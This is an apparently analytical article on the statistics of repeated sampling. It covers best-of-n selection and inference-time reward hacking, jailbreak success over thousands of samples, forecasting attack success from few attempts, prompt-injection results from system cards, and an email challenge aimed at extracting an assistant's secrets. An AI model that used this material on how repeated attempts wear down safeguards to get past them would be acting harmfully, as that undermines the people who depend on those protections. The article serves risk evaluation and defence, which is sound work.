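Here Z_c and Z_w are random draws from the limiting distributions, and β is the lead of the good outputs measured in units of the bad outputs' fluctuation. If α settles at a positive value, as it does for normal scores, there are three possible outcomes as n grows:

- β grows without limit, and the chance of picking a good output approaches 1.
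- β falls without limit, and the chance approaches 0.
- β settles at a finite value, and the chance settles somewhere in between.

If scores are normally distributed and there are enough outputs, the highest-scoring output will almost always come from the group with the wider spread, even if that group's mean is lower. If the spreads are equal, it will almost always come from the group with the higher mean. The intermediate case arises only when both groups have identical score distributions, where the selector chooses at random and succeeds with probability p.

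Even when generating more outputs makes an imperfect selector more likely to choose a good one, its failure rate falls slowly. A perfect selector fails only if all n outputs are bad, which has probability of about e^(−np) when p is small, so its failure rate falls exponentially. With p = 5%, every 45 extra outputs cut that rate by a factor of ten. An imperfect selector must also distinguish good outputs from a growing number of bad ones, some of which will score very well by luck. For normal scores with a wider spread among good outputs, Yano and colleagues show that its failure rate falls roughly as a power of n, with exponent (σ_c/σ_w)² − 1. If the means are equal and good outputs have 1.2 times the spread, the exponent is 0.44. Cutting the failure rate by a factor of ten then takes nearly 190 times as many outputs, ignoring some slowly changing factors.

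The case that matters most for selection is the one where good outputs have the higher mean score but bad ones have the wider spread. Choosing from a few outputs then helps, but choosing from very many hurts. The rough crossover formula for models A and B, n* = exp((Δμ)²/(2(Δσ)²)), applies here too. For example, if good scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and bad scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3, the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, so n* is exp(1/0.18), or about 260. If half the outputs are good, a direct calculation shows that the selector's success rate rises from 50% with one output to a peak of about 71% with around 16, then falls to 64% by 260 and back to 50% at about 3,500. Yano and colleagues report that n* matched the best number of outputs in their simulations, but in this example it is well past the peak.

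The condition is common in real scores, but its effect on overall accuracy can be so small that the average rises while accuracy on some problems falls steeply. With one of the reward models that Yano and colleagues tested, accuracy across all problems rose from 32.6% with 32 answers to 37.3% with 8,192, while accuracy on the subset harmed by over-selection fell from 15.8% to 3.7%.

### When more sampling hurts

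Researchers call it reward hacking when selecting harder for a score makes the real result worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that under best-of-n, average real quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If r(u) is the average real quality of outputs at percentile u of the selector's scores, the turning point is where

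∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor (1 + n ln u) is positive only for roughly the top 1/n of scores. Each extra draw makes the selector more likely to pick an output in that range and less likely to pick one below it. Extra draws therefore start to hurt when the outputs in that range are worse than those they replace.

The researchers demonstrated this with 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the selector's score equal to real quality except at the very top, where higher scores meant lower quality. As n increased, the quality of the response that best-of-n selected first rose and then collapsed. When the score was wrong for only the top 5% of responses, a softer selection rule, which sometimes passes over the top scorer, already gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n at around 50 samples. With that many samples, best-of-n picks from the misleading 5% about 92% of the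 time.

The same thing happens with scores that nobody has deliberately distorted. Yu and colleagues had a small Llama model answer school mathematics problems and used a reward model to choose among the answers. As the number of answers per problem grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

These failures don't reliably limit misuse, though, because users can improve the selector. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to recognise typical answers and lowered the scores of unusual ones. With this penalty, accuracy on the school problems was 81.1% when the selector chose from 512 answers. Users who notice that the chosen outputs are getting worse can also choose from fewer. The decline also depends partly on how success is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*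 (2026) argues that the case against best-of-n may be overstated, since people often care more about how frequently the chosen output beats an alternative than about its average quality.

### Cheap and costly checks

Code is often easy to check, because a user can run it and see whether it does what they want. If each attempt works with probability 1%, a user who can test every attempt has a 95% chance of finding a working one among 300. Without any way to tell the attempts apart, the same user would have to pick one blindly and would succeed 1% of the time. The per-sample rate is the same in both cases, and the only difference is the cost of checking. (A test on the user's own machine is still imperfect if the code then has to work on someone else's.)

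Persuasion is much harder to check. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people who view a message more favourably do not necessarily change their attitudes, so a user has to measure attitude change directly. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on over 500,000 people, or roughly 800 people per advertisement. After allowing for sampling error, it estimated that the advertisements' real effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points in 2018 contests below the presidential level and 0.5 points in similar contests in 2020.

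These figures give a rough idea of what an accurate selector would cost. If voters are evenly split and m people see each advertisement, the measured result has a sampling variance of 2,500/m in squared percentage points, so

ρ = σ/√(σ² + 2,500/m)

With 800 people per advertisement, ρ is about 0.65 for the 2018 spread but only 0.27 for the 2020 spread. Raising ρ to 0.9 for the 2020 spread would take about 43,000 people per advertisement, though campaigns may need fewer if they reduce the noise by adjusting for voters' existing views. Simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that campaigns should still spend over 10% of their media budgets on testing. But a well-funded campaign can afford such tests far more easily than someone working alone.

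Fraud falls between these cases. A scammer can measure success directly by seeing who pays, but payments may be too rare to rank scripts quickly. Suppose one script gets a payment from 1 in 1,000 people and another from 2 in 1,000. After 10,000 messages with each, the scammer would expect 10 payments from the first and 20 from the second, which would leave some doubt about which script is better.

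A quick check can also be useful even if it is unreliable. Suppose 1% of outputs work, and a quick screen passes all of those along with 5% of the failures. About 17% of the outputs that pass will work. A user who picks one of them at random therefore has about a 17% chance of getting a working output, however many outputs they generate. But if the user can also run a slow test that is always right, they will need about six of those tests on average to find a working output, instead of 100 without the screen.

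## Repeated-sampling experiments on models

A user who can recognise a working answer, for example by running code to test it, needs only one of their attempts to succeed. Researchers can measure how often a model complies by sending it the same request thousands of times.

### The same request 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from five safety-trained models, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The requests were plainly worded and made no attempt to bypass the safety training. The researchers first collected each model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most likely next word. They then drew 10,000 random answers to every request at temperature 1, which samples words according to the model's own probabilities. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and any answer scoring at least 0.75 counted as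 harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On greedy answers, four of the five models look almost equally safe, with harmful answers to between one and five of the 313 requests. They differed widely after 10,000 samples, by which point Llama-3.1-8B had given a harmful answer to nearly three quarters of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to fewer than a fifth. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request and to more after that, so which of the two is safer depends on how many times a user asks.

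The two columns differ in decoding setting as well as in the number of answers, since a greedy answer isn't a random draw. The change of setting could explain some of the jump. But Angell and colleagues also found that the number of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as they drew more samples, which the change of setting can't explain.

The judge's mistakes are a bigger worry, because 10,000 draws give it 10,000 chances to be wrong. If it mislabelled just 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo's result puts a limit on this. Even if all of its "harmful" answers were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the judge would be wrong about only 1 answer in 50,000. At that error rate, false alarms could explain about 18 percentage points of another model's score, but not 64 or 74. (The judge could still make more mistakes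 on some models' answers than on others'.)

Seeing no harmful answers in 10,000 samples does not prove that a request is safe. If the model answers harmfully once in 3,300 attempts on average, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answers in 10,000.

### Why the last requests take so long

For a single request with per-sample rate p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, falls exponentially. Averaged over a whole set of requests, though, failure falls much more slowly. Earlier experiments, on mathematics problems and on harmful requests, had found that the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is roughly a·k⁻ᵇ, a power law. (Strictly, the power law holds for the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is nearly the same as the unsolved share once most tasks are solved.)

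Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. They reanalyzed the data from those experiments, which covered 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, and confirmed that each task on its own follows the exponential. The power law comes from the mix of tasks. After k attempts, nearly all tasks with a success rate well above 1/k are solved, so most of those left have rates below about 1/k. How fast the unsolved share shrinks therefore depends on how many tasks have very low rates.

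Suppose the density of per-sample rates near zero is C·pᵇ⁻¹. The share of tasks with a rate below 1/k is then C·k⁻ᵇ/b, which is already a power law. The exact result for large k has the same exponent and a slightly different constant:

share unsolved ≈ C·Γ(b)·k⁻ᵇ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law across tasks arises only if the density has this shape near zero. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many tasks unsolved.

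One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow a power law. Its share of harmful requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power of k, because every request succeeded within the sampling budget and there was no group of very hard ones to slow the decline. A power law would therefore understate the risk from repeated sampling of this model.

The power law can't continue forever on a real test set. With only 159 requests, the curve becomes exponential again once the model has complied with every request except the one with the lowest success rate. If the model would never comply with some requests, success levels off below 100%. Forecasts that extend a power law far beyond the data assume that neither happens within the forecast range.

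### A worked example

To put numbers on this, we need a distribution of per-sample rates. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and density

p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The mean is α/(α + β). To find the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts, multiply the density by (1 − p)ᵏ and integrate over p. The extra factor just raises β by k, so the integral is another Beta function:

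share unsolved = B(α, β + k)/B(α, β) = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β)Γ(α + β + k))

For large k this is approximately Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)·k^(−α). It is a power law with exponent α, as expected, since the density near zero behaves like p^(α−1).

The same result follows from considering the attempts one at a time. If the first j attempts at a randomly chosen task fail, the chance that the next one succeeds is α/(α + β + j). This chance falls with each failure, even though the model hasn't changed, because each failure is evidence that the task is hard.

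*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. The mean rate is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, but few tasks are close to it. About 30% have a rate below 1%, including 12% below 1 in 1,000, while 11% have a rate above 25%. The next table compares success at k attempts for this mixture with 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which would apply if every task had a rate of 9.1%.

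| Attempts per task (k) | Success, Beta(0.4, 4) | Success, all tasks at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | practically 100% |

The large-k approximation is already good enough at 100 attempts, where it gives 73.2%. Solving 99% of the tasks would take 49 attempts at each if they were all identical, but it takes about 370,000 with the mixture.

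The gap follows from Jensen's inequality. For k above 1, the function 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is concave in p, rising steeply at first and then flattening out, and the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average. At 100 attempts, a task with a 9% rate is already almost certain to succeed, so raising its rate to 50% adds almost nothing, while lowering it to 0.1% cuts its chance of success to under 10%. Spreading the rates out while keeping the same mean can therefore only reduce average success at k attempts.

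The success rate at k attempts is therefore at least the published average for one attempt, and at most what the independence formula gives for that average. In the example, the bounds at 100 attempts are 9.1% and 99.99%, so the average alone barely narrows the range. Reporting only the average understates what a persistent user can get, but applying the formula to it may overstate the risk by nearly as much as is possible.

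### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Angell and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers for their experiment. They then developed a method that takes less computation. It uses importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting them. Other researchers have tried to use ordinary samples to forecast success over many attempts.

Estimating each request's rate from 100 attempts and putting these rates into the formula one by one makes the forecast too low. This method avoids treating all requests as identical, but it exaggerates the differences between them, because sampling noise makes the measured rates more spread out than the true ones. By Jensen's inequality, this extra spread also lowers the forecast. For example, a request with a rate of 0.5% produces no successes in 100 attempts about 61% of the time. The forecaster then treats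 it as impossible, although 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success with a probability of over 99%.

Feng and colleagues measured the size of this underestimate. They ran three automated attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on 159 harmful requests, with two judges, which gave 12 combinations. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The obvious forecasting method was too low in 11 combinations and exactly right in the other, where every request succeeded. Its average error was 12 percentage points.

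Their own method, SABER, fits a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes for each request. This allows for the fact that zero successes in 100 can mean a low rate as well as an impossible request. It then starts from the success rate actually measured at n attempts and extends it to N:

share unsolved at N = (share unsolved at n) × (n/N)^α

In the worked example, 26.4% of tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts. With α = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 26.4% × 0.398, or 10.5% unsolved. The exact figure is 10.6%.

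On the real data, the average error fell to 1.66 points. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 results in its main table. The largest error was 6 points, when SABER predicted 82.5% and the attack succeeded on 88.6% of requests. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high, so a developer relying on the method should expect it to understate the risk slightly.

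The method also worked with much less data. In one combination, it used ten attempts per request to predict a 93.1% success rate at 50 attempts. The measured rate was 93.3%, and the obvious approach predicted 70.6%. When the researchers used only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. They also predicted how many attempts it would take to succeed on 95% of requests. In three cases they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

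The exponent α determines how quickly the share of requests on which an attack has not yet succeeded falls with more attempts. Halving that share takes 5.7 times as many attempts when α is 0.4 and 2.4 times as many when α is 0.8. Feng and colleagues describe a small α as rapid amplification of risk, but their formula implies the opposite. Because α can differ between attacks, one attack can succeed less often than another on the first attempt and still be more dangerous over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt, overtook it at 15 attempts, and led by 92.6% to 75.2% at 1,000.

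The choice of judge also noticeably affected the measured success rate. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, success at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. That gap is nearly six times SABER's average error, so for some purposes better judges would help more than better extrapolation.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also fit a Beta distribution to the counts and compared this with two older methods. They had 10,000 recorded attempts at each programming problem, mathematics problem and harmful request, so they could forecast from a small part of the data and check the forecasts against the rest. Across models and datasets, the Beta fit came closest to the true figures. Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier method, which sorts the measured rates into bins before fitting a curve, consistently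 underestimated success at large k.

The most common method did worst. It plots success at k attempts on logarithmic scales, draws a straight line through the points and extends it. The line often reached success rates above 100%. All the points come from the same samples, so they share the same errors. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the later part. For example, if the true unsolved share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2, it falls from 100% at one attempt to 15% at ten. Extending that slope on logarithmic scales to 1,000 attempts gives a prediction of 0.4% unsolved, while the true figure is 2.6%.

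Kazdan and colleagues also changed how attempts are divided among tasks. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, because at large k it makes no difference whether an easy task has a success rate of 25% or 75%. In a simulation with 64 tasks and only 256 attempts, the typical error in forecasting success at 1,000 attempts was about 0.2 percentage points with this rule and 0.4 when every task got an equal share. The binned method was off by 5 points with the new rule and 17 with equal shares. But the simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution, so the test favored forecasts that assume one. On the real data, the researchers found it hard to isolate any benefit from the new rule.

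Most of SABER's tests extrapolate by a factor of ten or less, and Kazdan and colleagues could not measure rates below 1 in 10,000. They point out that developers need forecasts for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude higher. Over that range, a small error in α can produce a large relative error in the forecast. If α is really 0.3 in the worked example and the forecaster uses 0.4, the predicted unsolved share at 1,000 attempts is 10.5% instead of 13.2%, which makes little difference. At a million attempts, the forecast is 0.7% instead of 1.7%. Both methods also assume that every attempt is a fresh draw with the same probability, so they don't account for attackers who learn from their failures.

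### Several attempt counts in system cards

Some developers now publish success rates for more than one number of attempts, which can be compared with the independence formula. Most of the published figures concern prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 charts results on a Gray Swan benchmark at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives these as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports rates for up to 15 attempts on a newer benchmark, built with Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States. That card also covers other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The coding and computer-use rows below come from separate tests with an automated attacker. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's February 2026 coverage of that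 model's card.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts (k) | Measured success at k | Independence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
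| Claude Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 200 | 17.5% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | practically 100% |

The formula overestimates attack success in every row, though by only one or two percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, where few attacks succeeded. With 200 attempts the gap is large, even though the coding attacker refined its attacks as it went, which should have made later attempts more successful than the formula assumes. The scenarios must therefore differ greatly in how vulnerable they are.

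The three figures for the older benchmark suggest how the targets differ. A Beta distribution fitted to the results at 1 and 10 attempts would predict about 85% success at 100 attempts, well above the measured 63%. A cruder model fits much better. If the attack works on 7.5% of attempts against 63% of targets and never works against the other 37%, success should be 4.7% at one attempt, 34.0% at ten and 63.0% at 100. Three numbers can't prove that such a split exists, but whether it does matters for forecasting. With a split, another 900 attempts would gain the attacker nothing, whereas under a power law success would keep rising.

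In Anthropic's computer-use tests of Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the overall average doesn't match the rate in any scenario.

Comparisons between models also change with the number of attempts. On the newer benchmark, an attacker was about 15 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5 with one attempt, but 10 times as likely with 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the others ran through their public services, which may have had some. In the computer-use tests, attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded slightly less often without extended thinking (6.21%) than with it (7.14%), yet the attacker broke nine scenarios without it and seven with it.

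Safeguards can lower the average success rate of attacks but do much less against repeated attempts. In computer-use tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. That increase is probably noise, but there is no sign that the safeguards helped at 200 attempts.

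The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 has a clearer example. Anthropic tested several models against a stronger automated attacker, with and without probes that look for injected instructions. For Opus 5 with extended thinking, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. For Fable 5.1, the probes cut the share from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt fell only from 38 to 36.

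Two hundred attempts may be more than most attackers get. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know their target in advance and risk detection with each attempt. Someone running an open model on their own computer faces no such risk, so the 10,000 samples in Angell and colleagues' experiment are realistic for a user with enough computing power.

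Details of the set-up can matter as much as the number of attempts. In July, Anthropic reported a computer-use success rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 without extended thinking, with one scenario broken. Gray Swan then discovered that the model had in fact been thinking in those runs. In September, with the correct setting, the rate was 3.57% and the attacker broke four scenarios. (The September tests also let safety classifiers pass some requests to older models, which may account for part of the change.)

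An attack success rate can also be an average over individual attacks, even when the attacker had many attempts. In a post about browser use, Anthropic reported a 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. This is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments broken. If every environment were equally vulnerable, the attacker would break about 76% of them. If the successes were concentrated, the attacker could have broken as few as one environment.

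Anthropic has published success rates at several attempt counts more consistently than other developers. VentureBeat noted in February that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 gave no success rates by number of attempts. OpenAI has since included a test with n attempts in its GPT-6 Astra card. Anthropic has retired the older Gray Swan benchmark, on which its models had nearly reached the best possible score, and the highest attempt count in its benchmark results has fallen from 100 to 15. In its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation the company reports.

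## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A model that passes every test may never fail, or may fail too rarely for the test to catch. If the tests are independent and each fails with probability p, all m of them pass with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

If a model passes m tests without a failure, 3/m is an upper 95% bound on its failure rate, because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in about 95% or more of such test runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. After a thousand tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million such tests.

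### Six thousand failed attacks on one assistant

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval set up an AI assistant named Fiu with a file of secrets and invited anyone to extract them by email. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days. By the June follow-up, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026), more than 2,000 people had sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody had got the secrets.

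If none of 6,000 test emails extracts the secrets, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000, on the success rate. At that rate, another 6,000 similar emails would extract the secrets three times on average.

Some people are much better at this than others, so the emails did not all have the same chance of success. The bound still holds for the average success rate of the attempts, as long as they are independent. The chance that all of them fail is the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ, which, for a given average, is largest when every attempt has the same probability. But the average is little help in detecting a rare expert. Suppose one person in 2,000 can break the assistant with half of their emails, and nobody else can break it at all. If 2,000 people drawn at random from this population send three emails each, there is about a 42% chance that every email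 fails.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of a larger contest run by Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 successes.

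Fiu ran on the newer Claude Opus 4.6, which may be harder to attack, but its attackers also had less information. Contest participants could read the conversation the agent was working on, knew exactly which action to trigger, and saw how the agent responded. Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to answer emails because replying to all of them would have cost too much, so a failed attacker learned nothing that would improve the next attempt. Irarrázaval thinks an attack spread over 20 back-and-forth emails is more dangerous than 20 separate emails.

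The attempts weren't independent either. At first Fiu processed emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. It also started skipping emails that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times before giving each email a fresh context. Some of the 6,000 emails were therefore much weaker tests than they would have been on an ordinary day.

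The programmer Willison (2026) commented that 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated approach will fail. They also do not guarantee that the same model will resist attacks in another product. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests, attackers with 200 attempts never broke Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, but broke it 57.1% of the time when it operated a desktop computer, even with safeguards.

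A large m can also consist of a few situations repeated many times. Willison quotes Anthropic on a test that it commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, in which none of 720 attacks in 72 scenarios succeeded against three Claude models. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound would be 3/720, or 0.4%. But if an attack either always works in a scenario or never does, repeating it adds nothing, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%. (In The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, a researcher who targeted the same product reports success in 60 to 80% of a handful of runs.)

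Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for a wide range of bad behaviour with around 100,000 queries derived from about 750 seed instructions. If a behaviour never appeared, the upper bound on its rate would be 1 in 33,000 if we count queries, or 1 in 250 if we count seeds. The company writes that a test of this size is "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures".

### From failed queries to a forecast

Two queries may both get no harmful answers in a test, even though one would get one once in 200 tries and the other once in a billion. Counting zero harmful answers for both misses this difference. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of getting a harmful answer. They use the highest estimates to forecast how high these probabilities will go among a much larger number of queries.

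Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. If p(1,000) is 2%, then one query in 1,000 gets a harmful answer more than 2% of the time. A developer who knows p(n) for large n can calculate all three of Jones and colleagues' risk measures:

- The forecast for worst-query risk among n queries is p(n) itself.
- Behaviour frequency, the share of queries above a threshold τ, is 1/n′, where n′ is the number at which p(n′) = τ.
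- Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output from n queries, takes a simulation. Jones and colleagues draw queries at random, with measured probabilities for ordinary queries and forecast ones for queries too rare to appear in the test.

To forecast p(n), they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p, from −2.63 at one in a million to 0.37 at 50%, and has no upper or lower limit. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the method can't produce the forecasts above 100% that straight lines fitted to success at k attempts often gave.

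Jones and colleagues then assume that the highest scores behave as in the Gumbel case of the extreme value theorem. In that case, the share of queries scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), falls exponentially once ψ is high enough, so its logarithm is a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

Write Q(n) for the score that one query in n exceeds. The share of queries above it is 1/n by definition, so

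log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and converting back gives p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The paper's equation 5 has log n − b where it should have log n + b.

Jones and colleagues find a and b by using least squares to fit a line to only the ten highest scores in the test. They call this the Gumbel-tail method.

Suppose that in a test, the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when n grows tenfold. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in n reduces −ln p by a third of its remaining value.

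| Queries (n) | −ln p(n) | p(n), forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The sign is evidently a misprint. With it, the same line would put the worst of 1,000 queries at 99%, although the line was fitted to a measured value of 0.01%.

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. An elicitation probability above 10% should occur in about one query in 2.6 million.

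In principle, the mean elicitation probability over all possible queries, p̄, is enough to calculate aggregate risk. If n queries are drawn independently and each produces one output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ. But p̄ is hard to measure with a small test because it depends heavily on rare queries. In the example, the top 1% of queries add about 1.3 in a million to the mean, and all the others together add at most 1 in a million. The top 0.1% alone account for more than half of the mean, and a test of 1,000 queries would include about one of them. A million queries would have at least a 73% chance of producing a harmful output, though even the worst query among them would probably produce one on only about 6.5% of tries.

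The forecast also magnifies measurement errors. If the top 0.1% really start at 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries falls from 0.2% to 0.04%. A threefold error in the test becomes a roughly fivefold error in the forecast.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 different queries. They removed queries that already contained a key word from the answer, since a real attacker would not know it. They measured elicitation probabilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models from before safety training.

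Next, they split the queries into non-overlapping sets, each with a small part for testing and a large part to stand in for real use. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the measured maximum.

Their baseline model treats −log p as log-normally distributed. This is the same as fitting a normal curve to the scores of all the test queries, using their mean and standard deviation. Ordinary queries therefore determine its forecast for the extreme ones.

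The table gives the average error in powers of ten, ignoring its direction. An error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Measure | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a large factor, about 50, but the elicitation probabilities themselves vary over many powers of ten. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail error for worst-query risk from about 2.0 to 1.3 but hardly changed the log-normal error.

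The average error also hides a split between good and very bad forecasts. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500.

For safety, an underestimate is usually worse than an overestimate. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline. Even a perfect value of p(n), the level that one query in n exceeds on average, would be too low about 63% of the time, because that is how often at least one of n queries exceeds it. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, which is too low a figure. The Gumbel-tail method's rate is well below 63%, which suggests that its forecasts tend to be too high.

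The log-normal baseline did worst at forecasting behaviour frequency, where its forecasts were off by a factor of several thousand, compared with about six for the Gumbel-tail forecasts. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold, so a typical test would contain no such query. At thresholds this high, a moderate error in the height of the tail causes a huge error in the forecast frequency.

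The researchers also tested whether the forecasts could guide a decision. A tester with a fixed budget wants to find the single most effective query, and can generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better, more expensive one. Choosing the model by forecast was right in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they extended further ahead.

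In experiments on whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, the Gumbel-tail method had about half the baseline's error on individual questions. But when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

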